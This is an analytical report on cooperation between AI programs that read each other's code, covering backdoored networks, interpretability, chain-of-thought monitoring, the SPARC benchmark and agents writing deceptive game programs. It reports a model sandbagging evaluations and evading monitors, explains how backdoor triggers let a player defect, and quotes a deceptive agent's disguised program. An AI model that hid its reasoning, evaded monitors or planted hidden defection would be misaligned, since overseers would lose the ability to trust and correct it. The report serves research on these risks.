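In an open-source game, the harm a backdoor can do depends on who controls the network's input. In a one-shot game, a backdoor in player 1's own network is of little use to player 1, because the network reads player 2's submission and player 1 cannot put a trigger there. In a repeated game, the network also reads player 1's earlier moves or messages, so player 1 can use these to insert the trigger whenever it wants to defect. A backdoor is dangerous even in a one-shot game if player 2 got its network from player 1. Player 1 could then submit a program that defects and contains the trigger that makes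 player 2's network cooperate.

An undetectable backdoor closely resembles the undetectable deviations described by Duclaux and colleagues, which leave only the equilibria of the original game. A reader that cooperates with honest networks must cooperate just as often with backdoored ones because it cannot tell them apart.

By the same reasoning, a training method would rule out undetectable backdoors of this kind if an efficient verifier could often prove its networks safe against small changes in the input. The verifier could not prove this for a backdoored network, since small changes do alter its answers, so the test would distinguish backdoored networks from normally trained ones. The argument applies to triggers within the range of changes that the proof covers. Certified training is an attempt at such a method.

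### Disarming a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues also discuss how to make a backdoor harmless without detecting it. The customer can add random noise to each input before the classifier sees it, which blurs the small, precise change the trigger requires. This works if the customer knows roughly how large the change can be. But a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that survives it. The backdoors in their first result also survive a few more rounds of ordinary training.

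Another defence is to check the training itself, including whether the random numbers were really random. This requires a standard training method and makes training much more expensive.

All these remedies suit a customer better than an opponent, because a customer owns the classifier and can add noise or retrain it, while player 2 has no control over how player 1's network runs. The shared device could add noise to every input, but the players would know this when they chose their networks.

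*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) also narrows the threat. It considers attackers who plant a backdoor only through the labels of the training data. For the attack to work, ordinary training must be able to learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can then learn the same rule by running the same training.

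Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the secret was a single position in the text, but both stayed at chance when it amounted to a cryptographic puzzle.

This is reassuring for someone worried about poisoned data, but it does not help much against a hostile owner. Kaneko excludes attackers who write the weights directly or choose the random numbers, and a player can do both with its own submission. The defender also needs examples of triggers, which someone reading a network for the first time does not have.

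### Looking inside and reading the reasoning

Interpretability tools place fewer requirements on a network than a proof does, and they work on much larger networks. One example is the adapter that could identify a model's hidden topic but not its trigger.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a tool for finding concepts in a model's activations that are ready to be put into words. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures how strongly each activation affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts. Gurnee and colleagues compare the concepts it finds to the contents of a "global workspace", the small part of a brain's activity available for report and deliberate reasoning, while most processing is automatic.

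A reader could use such a lens to check whether concepts related to deception are active in a network before it produces any output. The comparison also suggests that the lens could miss a rule such as "defect when this phrase appears", because the rule might run in the automatic part and never become something the model could report. Because the lens averages over many contexts, an effect that appears only after a rare trigger would probably barely show up.

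The easiest thing to inspect in a model that reasons in writing is its chain of thought, the text it produces before answering. A reader has to run the model in one situation to get this text, and learns little from it about what the model would do in others. The text may also omit the considerations that decide the outcome.

This evidence is weaker for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its own chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When instructed to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. According to the news site Forkast, the system card's measure of how well the model can control its chain of thought rose from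 16.1% to 60.9%.

Part of the concern is about Astra's architecture, a looped transformer that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing any text. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety researchers were worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until a model's reasoning became completely opaque.

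OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. It behaved better on ordinary tasks but was harder to catch than its predecessor when it tried to hide something. For an open-source game, the adversarial tests matter more than the ordinary tasks, because an owner who means to defect can instruct or train its model to keep signs of the plan out of its reasoning. OpenAI concludes that alignment auditing needs techniques beyond examining the chain of thought.

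### How good a reader has to be

Networks could cooperate before anyone fully understands them, because whoever reads the weights does not need to be certain what a network will do. With the default payoffs, catching slightly more than half of defectors would make defection unprofitable, provided that honest networks always pass.

But this rate has to hold for the networks that owners would choose, not for an average over a test set. The reader is part of a submission in an open-source game, so if players can revise their submissions, an owner can test networks on a copy of the reader. Suppose the reader catches 99% of the defecting networks that some training procedure produces. An owner who keeps generating them has an even chance of finding one that the reader misses within 69 attempts, and can then submit that one. Against this owner, the reader's success rate is close to zero. An owner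 who cannot see the reader, or who can make only a few attempts, would face a rate much closer to 99%.

A proof does not have this weakness. If the checker is sound, no number of attempts will produce a defecting network with a valid proof of cooperation. The proof need not explain the whole network, because the other player only needs to know that it will cooperate.

The two-parameter network from earlier, which cooperates when a·s + b is positive, shows how this could work. The shared device now sets s to 1 if there is a proof that each network cooperates when s = 1, and to 0 otherwise. The weight files no longer have to match. For these networks, the proof only has to show that a + b is positive.

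If both players submit (2, −1), both pass and both cooperate. A player who switches to another network that passes still cooperates and earns 3. A player who switches to one that fails sets s to 0 and earns at most 1, as with copy-checking. Mutual cooperation is therefore still an equilibrium, and it is less brittle because (4, −2) also passes. The process always ends if the check has a time limit, because neither network has to simulate the other.

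A larger network would have other inputs besides s, and the proof would have to cover all their possible values. Current tools could produce such a proof for a network with a few thousand parameters and a handful of inputs. An owner with a large model could let such a small network, or a few lines of code, make the final decision whenever s = 1. The promise would be credible because the owner would give up the freedom to reconsider in those cases.

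When the final decision is a single choice between two actions, a restricted proof can therefore replace full understanding. But many agreements involve more than a single choice. If cooperation means sharing research honestly for a year, there is no single output to check, and nobody can write down the set S of forbidden outputs that a verifier requires. A small network that decides to "cooperate" would leave the large one to carry out the decision. The other player would still have to judge what the large network will do from its weights, past behaviour or stated policy.

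## Language models predicting what a program will do: the SPARC benchmark

If an owner lets a short program make the final decision, the other player can read that program more easily than weights. The reader could be a language model, which can try to predict what any program will do but is sometimes wrong.

SPARC, short for Strategic Program Analysis for Reciprocal Cooperation, measures how often language models predict a program's behaviour correctly. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner presented it at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, in the same paper as their experiments with models that write programs for repeated games.

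### The task

SPARC contains 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, all from the Python library Axelrod. Of these, 154 are deterministic and 85 can make random choices. The strategies range from 23 to 278 lines of code and average 76.

A model reads the source code of one strategy and predicts whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The correct answer is "no" if the strategy defects even once. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found the correct answers by running the matches.

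Models saw each strategy in three forms. The plain form is the library's own code, including its comments. In simplified form, tit for tat looks like this:

```
class TitForTat(Player):
    """Cooperates first, then copies the other player."""

    def strategy(self, opponent):
        if len(self.history) == 0:     # opening round
            return C
        return opponent.history[-1]    # repeat their latest choice
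```

Here the description at the top gives the answer away. The *masked* form leaves out descriptions and comments and replaces the class names with uninformative labels. The *obfuscated* form also replaces the names of functions, variables and parameters with random strings. Obfuscated tit for tat would look roughly like this, with names invented for the example:

```
class Xq7Lw(Vn2Rt):
    def Bk9Zd(Hf4Jm, Pc8Ys):
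        if len(Hf4Jm.history) == 0:
            return C
        return Pc8Ys.history[-1]
```

The program's logic stays the same, so a model that follows the logic should still get the answer right. In about 2% of programs, the obfuscation tool left traces of the strategy's original name.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner prompted models either to answer "yes" or "no" immediately or to analyse the code step by step before answering. They gave reasoning models, which already work through a problem before answering, only the first kind of prompt.

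### How well the models did

The table gives accuracy in per cent for seven of the twelve models. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for immediate answers and the second for answers after step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Plain | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (reasoning model) | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.7 / 86.3 | 77.2 / 87.6 | 72.2 / 81.7 |
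| Kimi K2 | 80.1 / 86.7 | 75.9 / 85.9 | 77.2 / 83.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 / 85.1 | 78.8 / 85.1 | 78.0 / 83.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 56.4 / 75.1 | 58.1 / 75.1 | 43.6 / 65.6 |
| Mistral Small (24B) | 40.2 / 79.7 | 47.3 / 80.1 | 41.5 / 73.9 |

Step-by-step reasoning made the largest difference. It nearly doubled Mistral Small's accuracy on plain code, from 40.2% to 79.7%. It also made the gap between weak and strong models much smaller. Across the ten models that received both prompts, accuracy on plain code ranged from 40.2% to 81.7% when they answered immediately and from 75.1% to 86.7% when they reasoned first.

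Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the effect of obfuscation as minor, which is fair for the reasoning models, but some of the others became much less accurate. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4.1 Nano fell from 82.2% on plain code to 68.9% on obfuscated code. Differences of a point or two mean little, however. The published percentages fit a total of 241 programs better than the stated 239, and if the total is 241, o4-mini got only one more program right on masked code than on plain code.

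Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner do not report how many strategies have "yes" as the correct answer, so these figures lack an exact baseline for a model that always gives the same answer. Either "always yes" or "always no" must score at least 50%. Four models scored below 50% on at least one form of the code when they answered immediately.

Mistral Small's accuracy of 40.2% is too low for random guessing, so the model probably favoured the rarer answer. If it gave that answer almost every time, the answer is correct for roughly 40% of the strategies, and always giving the other answer would score about 60%. An accuracy of 88% would still be far above that baseline, but Qwen's 65.6% on obfuscated code would be only slightly above it.

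The models were also significantly less accurate on programs that make random choices. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because the correct answer can depend on chance. A program that defects with 7% probability in each round has a 48% chance of never defecting in ten rounds, so even a reader that understood it perfectly could do little better than guess whether it defected in a particular match. However, a program that makes random choices only after a defection behaves predictably against an unconditional cooperator.

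### What a player would still need to know

SPARC measures whether a model can predict if a program will cooperate with a cooperator. The correct answer is "yes" both for tit for tat and for a program that always cooperates. A selfish player would want to tell these two apart, because it could safely defect against the unconditional cooperator.

The ten-round limit hides further differences. One strategy in the library, which Morton Davis submitted to Robert Axelrod's first tournament, cooperates for ten rounds whatever its opponent does. According to Axelrod, it then defects if the opponent has ever defected. In a ten-round match, the opponent could defect every time without being punished. The correct answer in SPARC would still be "yes" if the program always defected from round eleven.

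More importantly for open-source games, the opponent in SPARC is always the same simple program. A model never has to predict how a strategy would respond to reading the model's own submission, or handle the circularity of two programs that each act on a prediction of the other.

This circularity can make even very short programs hard to predict. DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", is the version of FairBot with a limit on proof length. CupodBot reverses the rule and cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. Each program is a few lines long, but the outcome when they play each other was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues proved the answer in 2026. Tracing the code step by step, which helped a lot in SPARC, would not have been enough to solve it.

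Nobody wrote the library's strategies to mislead a language model. SPARC's obfuscation changes names, but a program's owner could also rearrange the logic or hide the condition for defecting in a harmless-looking calculation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did instruct some models to write misleading code, but only in their repeated games.

### Newer models, and models that can run code

The SPARC results are for models released by 2025, and current models would probably score higher. Much of the newer evidence comes from CruxEval, a benchmark in which a model predicts the output of a short Python function for a given input, or finds an input that produces a given output.

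A model with access to a computer can run the function instead of predicting what it will do. *Codoku* (2026) reports that GLM 5.2, working as an agent with this access, solved all 1,600 CruxEval tasks, each within five minutes. An agent could answer most of SPARC the same way, by playing the ten rounds, which is how Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner obtained the correct answers.

Running the code is less help when a player does not know what situation the program will face. In *The Path Not Taken*, Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark that comes closer to this problem. A model has to predict what a program does on one input and also work out how to change the input to bring about a particular behaviour. The team tested 13 models on 445 such pairs of tasks. In an open-source game, a player needs the second skill to find out what would make an opponent defect. The adapters that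 Goel and colleagues trained to describe weight changes failed at the similar task of naming the trigger for a hidden behaviour.

Models that work without tools are still sensitive to how a program is written. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) changed CruxEval's inputs and rewrote its programs without changing what they do. Accuracy was generally a little lower on the altered versions, but GPT-5.2's was substantially lower. Models also did much worse when the program ended in an error. Changing the prompt helped with this and improved most models' results on the original benchmark, but made GPT-5.2's worse. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the size of the drop may be out of date.

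*Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) describes a similar experiment with Java programs from a multilingual version of CruxEval. The researchers obfuscated the programs in four ways and ran each version to check that it still behaved like the original. Accuracy at predicting the output fell 11.7 points, from 83.1% to 71.4%. In SPARC, o4-mini's accuracy fell 3.4 points, but the comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ.

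### How accurate a reader has to be

None of these figures alone shows whether a language model reads programs well enough to support cooperation. The following calculation, which is not from Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, gives a first answer for the one-shot game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0.

Suppose each player submits a conditional cooperator, a program that consults a language model and cooperates if the model classifies the opponent as cooperative. The model classifies conditional cooperators and defectors correctly with the same probability q, and its errors in the two directions are independent. Two conditional cooperators then each cooperate with probability q, so each earns on average

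3q² + 5q(1 − q) + (1 − q)² = 1 + 3q − q².

If the model reads a program correctly with probability q, a player who switches to a program that always defects gets 5 when the model misreads it and 1 otherwise, for an average of 5 − 4q. Conditional cooperation scores higher on average when q is above about 0.63, where q² − 7q + 4 falls below zero.

| Reader's accuracy q | Conditional cooperator earns | Defector earns | A defector profits if misread more often than |
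|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.25 | 3.00 | 31% |
| 0.63 | 2.49 | 2.48 | 37% |
| 0.75 | 2.69 | 2.00 | 42% |
| 0.88 | 2.87 | 1.48 | 47% |
| 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 50% |

At 88% accuracy, o4-mini's best result, the payoff from cooperating is nearly twice the payoff from defecting. Switching to unconditional cooperation would also do worse, with a payoff of 3q, or 2.64. SPARC's question is easier than the one a player faces in an open-source game, but 88% is well above the 63% at which cooperating starts to beat defecting.

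Conditional cooperators still earn more than defectors even if the model's errors fall mostly on defectors. If 40% of the programs were defectors and all of the errors were on them, the model would misclassify 30% of defectors. A defector would then earn 2.20 on average, compared with 3 for a conditional cooperator.

The reader's worst case matters more than these averages because an owner can search for a defector that the reader misses, just as with networks. The last column gives the misreading rate above which such a defector profits. If the reader is right 88% of the time overall, a defector still profits when the reader misreads that program more than about 47% of the time.

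Such programs may not be rare. The reported percentages imply that o4-mini was wrong about 29 of 241 programs when the code was masked, an error rate of 12%. If it makes the same mistake whenever it reads the same program, it misjudges some programs every time, rather than each program 12% of the time. A defector that it always mistook for a cooperator would earn 5. An owner needs to find only one such defector, but Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner do not report how many of the errors were of this kind.

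Having a model read each program several times and taking a majority vote doesn't solve this, because voting reduces errors on programs the model usually reads correctly but increases them on programs it usually misreads. If a model is right 88% of the time on a given program, a majority vote over three independent readings is right 96% of the time. If it misreads a program 60% of the time, the vote is wrong 65% of the time.

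A player can also gain without defecting outright. Suppose a submission cooperates with probability x and its opponent's reader classifies it as cooperative with probability y. Its owner then earns

1 − x + 4y − xy.

Two ordinary conditional cooperators with q = 0.88 have x = y = 0.88. One player could make its program slightly more suspicious, so that it cooperates only 80% of the time. If the other player's model still classifies the program as cooperative 88% of the time, the first player's payoff rises from 2.87 to 3.02. To remove this gain, the model would have to classify the program as cooperative no more than about 83% of the time.

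The reader's verdict must therefore depend on how often a program cooperates, not only on whether it looks like a cooperator. For small changes at this point, the probability of a favourable verdict must fall by at least 0.6 for every unit of lost cooperation. Todorov and colleagues' model requires the same coupling when both players cooperate 88% of the time, from the formula (1 + p)/(4 − p) with p = 0.88.

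An honest owner could make its program easier to understand by stating an invariant, a relation that holds throughout the program's execution, such as "this program defects only after the opponent has defected". *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) includes a pilot experiment on whether a model predicts a program's output better when given an invariant that the researchers have checked against the source code. In a game, whoever reads the program would have to do that check, because a dishonest owner could state a false invariant.

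Invariants can also serve as steps in a proof, and a proof removes the need to trust the model's judgement. Duclaux and colleagues wrote their framework in Lean 4, a programming language in which a small core program checks every step of a proof. An owner could have a language model search for a proof that the owner's program cooperates under agreed conditions, and submit the proof with the program. If the model failed to find one, the owner might miss a chance to cooperate, but this would not help a defector.

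This depends on owners having programs that a model can prove such things about. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner did not use formal verification, and they leave open whether language models can write code that meets machine-checkable safety conditions.

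## Language models writing programs that read each other

In SPARC, a language model only has to predict what someone else's program will do, but to play an open-source game, it also has to write its own. Researchers have had models do both since 2025, mostly in games that last many rounds. Those results are harder to interpret because the players can also cooperate by reacting to each other's past moves, without reading any code.

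### Strategies that see only moves

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such reactions alone. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in plain English, and GPT-4o turned each strategy into a Python function that received the history of moves but not the opponent's code.

Willis and colleagues asked the models to write aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies, using three styles of prompt. The default prompt described the game directly, and the "refine" prompt also asked the model to criticise its strategy and rewrite it. The "prose" prompt described a situation such as a trade negotiation, without any game theory, and only later asked the model to adapt its plan to the game. The team collected 25 strategies for each combination of model, prompt style and type of strategy, or 450 in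 all, and checked the programs by hand before running them. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for a scenario about academics sharing their findings, so the team changed the setting to commercial engineering.

Matches used the default payoffs and lasted 1,000 rounds. Under the default prompt, GPT-4o's cooperative strategies cooperated with each other in almost every round and earned 3.00 per round. Most cooperative and neutral strategies opened by cooperating and then broadly followed tit for tat. Aggressive strategies earned 2.09 against cooperative ones and 1.81 against each other, while cooperative strategies earned 1.55 against aggressive ones.

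Willis and colleagues simulated populations of 12 players to see which instruction would spread. Each player followed one instruction and drew one of that instruction's 25 strategies at random for every match. After all the players had met, a copy of one player replaced another player picked at random. A player's chance of being copied was proportional to its total payoff. This repeated until all 12 players had the same instruction. An instruction with no advantage would take over with a probability equal to its initial share of the population.

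The table shows how often GPT-4o's populations ended up entirely aggressive, out of 100 runs each. In the runs with errors, each move had a 10% chance of flipping.

| Prompt | 4 of 12 aggressive at the start | The same, with errors | 8 of 12 aggressive at the start | The same, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| Refine | 19% | 28% | 49% | 63% |
| Prose | 13% | 23% | 35% | 60% |
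| *No advantage* | *33%* | *33%* | *67%* | *67%* |

Aggression was usually a disadvantage. The exception is the default prompt with eight aggressive players at the start, where the result almost exactly matches chance because the three types earn nearly the same total. In that population, an aggressive player's average payoffs against its 11 opponents add up to 21.37, a cooperative player's to 21.38 and a neutral player's to 21.37. Aggressive players lose payoff when they fight each other, and cooperative players lose just as much because they meet so many aggressive ones.

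Errors mostly helped aggressive strategies. Willis and colleagues suggest that this is because a defection might be accidental when errors are possible, which weakens the case for retaliating. Claude's strategies performed badly with errors. Under the default prompt, its cooperative strategies earned at least 2.98 against each other and against neutral strategies when there were no errors, but only about 2.07 when there were.

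GPT-4o's cooperative strategies cooperate almost perfectly with one another, which leaves almost no room for shared code to increase cooperation. Cooperation in a long match between programs that can read each other is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that the reading made a difference.

### Ten rounds of rewriting

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the programs each other's code in experiments where both players were copies of Kimi K2, an open-weight language model. Each player wrote a plan in words and then a Python function to carry it out, and the two functions played a ten-round match. The players then revised their programs and played again, for ten "meta-rounds" in total. Each pairing of agents had ten independent runs.

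A model and the program it writes have access to different information.

| | Language model, before writing | Its program, during the match |
|---|---|---|
| **Opponent's code** | The version from the previous meta-round | The current version |
| **Moves** | All earlier meta-rounds | The current match so far |

A model therefore never sees the program that its own program is about to face. Only its program can read that text, and it must use ordinary code, such as a search for certain words, because it cannot call the language model. Each program also receives its own source code, so it can compare the two texts without quining.

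The players faced each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the default payoffs, and in the Coin Game. The Coin Game is played on a small grid that holds one coin in each player's colour. A player gains one point for taking either coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses two points, so a cooperative player takes only coins of its own colour.

All the agents were told to maximise their score. *Payoff-maximising* agents had no other goal. *Cooperative* agents were also told to avoid deceiving or harming the opponent. *Deceptive* agents could mislead the opponent whenever it helped them. They were told that the opponent would see their code, and were asked to build in any deception "without revealing it in the code".

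### How much the programs used the code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used an Opponent Script Access Score to measure how much programs read their opponents' code. The method marks the input that contains the opponent's code and follows it through the program's assignments, function calls and conditions. A program that defects whenever the opponent's code contains the word "random" would raise the score, but tit for tat would not, because it uses only moves.

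In both games, the score was highest in the first meta-round and then fell sharply. This is because the model has no information about its opponent in the first meta-round, so only the program can adapt. From the second meta-round on, the model receives the opponent's previous program and can write its response into its new program. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, classified only 9.9% of responses in the later meta-rounds as showing no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

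So the language model took over most of the reading, but it read the opponent's earlier program, and its response may no longer fit if the opponent has since changed that program. Glass argues that a strategy's executable part becomes vestigial once a language model does the analysis. These results partly support that view, although in this experiment only the executable part could read the opponent's current submission.

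In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time as the models replaced their code analysis with variants of tit for tat. In the Coin Game, the programs grew more complex until shortly before the end.

All three types of agent generally earned the most against cooperative agents. Payoff-maximising and deceptive agents exploited cooperative agents only moderately. Payoff-maximising agents did best in the Coin Game, while the results in the Prisoner's Dilemma depended on which types were paired. Deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents in either game.

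The judge also labelled each program's tactics. Cooperative agents mostly built defences against the opponent's last program and sometimes copied parts of it. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly used feints, which are programs that seem designed mainly to mislead. But the judge saw each agent's private plan, where a deceptive agent was supposed to describe its deception, while the opponent saw only the code. The labels are therefore evidence that agents tried to mislead their opponents, but they do not show whether the attempts worked.

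### A program with a hidden plan

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner print in full a program that a deceptive agent wrote for the ninth meta-round of a Coin Game against a payoff-maximising agent. In its plan, the deceptive agent first analyses the opponent's previous program, which always walked towards a coin according to a fixed rule. The opponent's program inspected the other player's code only to see whether it accounted for the grid's wrap-around edges, a check the deceptive agent dismisses as meaningless. Such a check could raise a program's access score without affecting its play.

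The deceptive agent planned to predict the opponent's next step and choose the best reply to it. It wanted to disguise this as a simple greedy rule, with misleading comments and a decoy function. The core of the finished program looks like this, with shorter names, without the helper functions, and with comments added to summarise the parts left out:

```
def strategy_function(state, ..., opponent_program_code):
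    # find both players and both coins on the grid
    for move, square in get_adjacent_positions(me).items():
        goal = pick_target(rival, square, my_coin, rival_coin)
        step = get_wrap_move(rival, goal)
        rival_square = get_adjacent_positions(rival)[step]
        score = score_after(square, rival_square, my_coin, rival_coin)
        # remember the move with the highest score
    return best_move
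```

The program receives the opponent's current code but never uses it. It predicts the opponent's step using a rule the model took from the previous meta-round, so the prediction can fail if the opponent has since changed its rule.

The code kept little of the disguise. It lacks the decoy function, and the coding prompt had ruled out comments. Anyone who follows the loop can see that it tries each move, simulates a reply and compares the scores.

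The program also appears to contain a mistake. The function `pick_target` should receive the moving player's coin first, but the program puts its own coin first even when it simulates the opponent. Unless the variable names are misleading, the simulated opponent chases the wrong coin. The plan's code sketch has the same error, but the plan's prose description states the opponent's preferences correctly. Someone who read only that description would be unintentionally misled about what the program does.

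### Program equilibrium or tit for tat

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner claim that their agents reach approximate program equilibria. They base this on replicator dynamics, which model how a large population changes when successful types spread. Let xᵢ be the share of agents with instruction i, and let the matrix A hold the average payoff of each instruction against each other one. The share xᵢ then changes at the rate

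xᵢ·[(Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx].

Here (Ax)ᵢ is the average payoff of instruction i against the current population, and xᵀAx is the average payoff of the whole population. An instruction spreads if its average payoff is higher than the population's.

In the Coin Game, payoff-maximising agents took over the whole population. The Prisoner's Dilemma had two stable outcomes, one with only cooperative agents and one with only deceptive agents.

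This test is much weaker than the one for program equilibrium. A population is stable here if neither of the other two instructions can spread from a small share, whereas in a program equilibrium no program can earn more against the one in place. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner do not report searching for a better program. Each entry in A is also an average over many programs, so an instruction can be stable even if some programs written under it are easy to exploit.

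Duclaux and colleagues apply replicator dynamics to their eight programs rather than to instructions, so a stable population in their model is at least an equilibrium among those eight. They also differ in seeing the cooperative equilibrium as the one to prevent, because they worry that AI agents meant to check each other's work might collude instead.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the models settled on variants of tit for tat, but a better program is easy to find because their prompts state how many rounds a match lasts. Two tit for tat programs earn 30 points each over ten rounds. A player who switches to a program that cooperates nine times and then defects earns 32, because the opponent has no round left to retaliate.

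Other strategies that respond only to moves have the same problem. When both players know which round is the last, both will defect in it. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in the ninth round, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. A model could punish a late defection in the next meta-round, but the prompt also gives the number of meta-rounds.

Programs that read code can avoid this. Suppose both players submit a copy-check program that repeats its choice in all ten rounds. A player who changes their program in any way earns at most 10 points instead of 30, so full cooperation is an exact program equilibrium.

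The decline in code reading matters for the claim because, without reading, cooperation between tit for tat programs is at best an approximate equilibrium, in which a player could add 2 points to a score of 30. It is better described as ordinary reciprocity between players who do not exploit the end of the match.

Another experiment by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner comes closer to testing code reading. They asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, and suggested ways to analyse the opponent's code, such as counting how often "DEFECT" and "COOPERATE" appear. The two programs in each match came from separate requests. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

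This avoids the brittleness of the copy-check program, since differently worded programs cooperated. But two tit for tat programs would also keep cooperating after mutual cooperation, and the prompt recommended tit for tat as a fallback when the analysis was inconclusive. A program that counts words is also easy to fool. In the 2013 tournament, the program that searched its opponent's text for suspicious words came last.

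A simple control would replace the opponent's code with a blank text. If the programs cooperated just as often, reading the code contributed nothing to their cooperation. A single-round match would be a stricter test, because the programs would have no past moves to react to.

### Best responses written by a language model

In December 2025, Lin and colleagues proposed Programmatic Iterated Best Response (PIBR) as an alternative to networks that read each other's weights. Its central step is the search for a better program. Two agents take turns looking for a best response, which is a policy that earns a player as much as possible against a given opponent, and OpenAI's o4-mini writes the programs.

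1. The other agent's program stays fixed. The model reads it and writes a program in response.
2. The new program runs in an isolated environment. If it crashes or fails a unit test, which is a small automatic check, the error message becomes feedback.
3. The new program plays several episodes against the fixed one. The record of states, actions and rewards becomes feedback as well.
4. An automatic procedure uses the feedback to revise the model's prompt, and the model tries again. After a set number of attempts, the other agent takes its turn.

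The revision in step 4 uses "textual gradients", a technique from the TextGrad system. When a neural network learns, a gradient shows which way to change each weight. A textual gradient is a written criticism that guides changes to a prompt in the same way. One such criticism might be that the agent waits too long before picking up food.

After the last turn, PIBR returns the pair of programs with the highest combined reward, even if that pair came from an early turn.

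Lin and colleagues tested PIBR on three matrix games, in which each agent picks one of three actions and both receive the same payoff. The Climbing Game has these payoffs:

| | Partner plays 0 | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Play 0** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Play 1** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Play 2** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

This game is difficult for agents that learn by trying actions at random. Against a partner who plays all three actions equally often, the average payoff is −6.3 for action 0, −7.7 for action 1 and 3.7 for action 2. Such an agent learns to avoid action 0, even though it leads to the best outcome.

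PIBR reached the best outcome, a payoff of 11 for each agent, almost immediately. It was equally fast in a simpler coordination game, where the best outcome is 3 each. In the Penalty Game, two outcomes give both agents 10, and the agents receive a penalty if they aim for different ones. PIBR settled on one of these two outcomes after a single update.

These results provide little evidence about the value of reading code. A model that knows the payoffs of the Climbing Game can look for the largest one. The partner's program is more likely to help in the Penalty Game, where the payoffs alone do not settle which of the two best outcomes to choose. Lin and colleagues do not report a comparison with a model that could not see the partner's code.

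The last task was Level-Based Foraging, in which two agents move around a 5×5 grid and must load each piece of food together. They share the reward, and a penalty encourages them to finish quickly. Some episodes came close to the best known combined reward of about 0.554, but the average varied a lot and fell in later steps. PIBR returned the programs from step 16, when the combined reward was highest. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the results are not yet stable.

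### What the final programs read

Lin and colleagues state that the opponent's code influences how the model writes a program but is not an input to that program, so the final programs do not read each other when they run.

In the Climbing Game, both final programs choose action 0 every time. A comment in one of them ends with the request "Please keep playing 0." Comments have no effect when a program runs, but the other agent's model reads them on its next turn, so they can serve as messages.

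The foraging programs adapt to their partner based only on its moves. Each one counts how often the partner has recently moved towards each piece of food, and becomes more likely to head for the food the partner seems to want. Lin and colleagues wanted shared code to replace this kind of inference from past behaviour.

Because the programs ignore each other's code, they are ordinary strategies. If neither agent can improve by changing its own program, the two programs form a Nash equilibrium of the original game. That is enough for the coordination tasks in these experiments, because the agents have the same goal and the best joint outcome is already an equilibrium without shared code.

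In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the same procedure would fail. Suppose both programs always cooperate at first. The first agent's best response is to defect, which earns it 5 instead of 3. The second agent then does best by defecting too, and after that neither can improve. PIBR records each pair of programs after an update and returns the pair with the highest combined reward. Here it would return the first recorded pair, in which one agent earns 5 and the other earns nothing.

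Lin and colleagues say PIBR seeks program equilibria instead of ordinary ones. That would at least require the final programs to receive each other's code, and even then cooperation could break down. Against εGroundedFairBot, a program that always cooperates and another copy of εGroundedFairBot both earn 3, and both are best responses. If the model chooses the simpler program, the other agent's best response is to defect, and the agents end up in mutual defection again. The method would need a rule that favours conditional cooperation when two programs earn the same.

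### Cooperation without shared code

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models cooperate under arrangements that do not require players to read each other's code. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, played the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other social dilemmas with instructions to maximise their own points. In one-shot games without any of these arrangements, the recent models almost always defected.

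The next table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column gives the averages after replicator dynamics shifted the population towards the models with the highest payoffs.

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation: new partners each round, who see each other's recent actions | 0.32 | Not calculated |
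| Reputation that also covers the past partners' histories | 0.23 | Not calculated |
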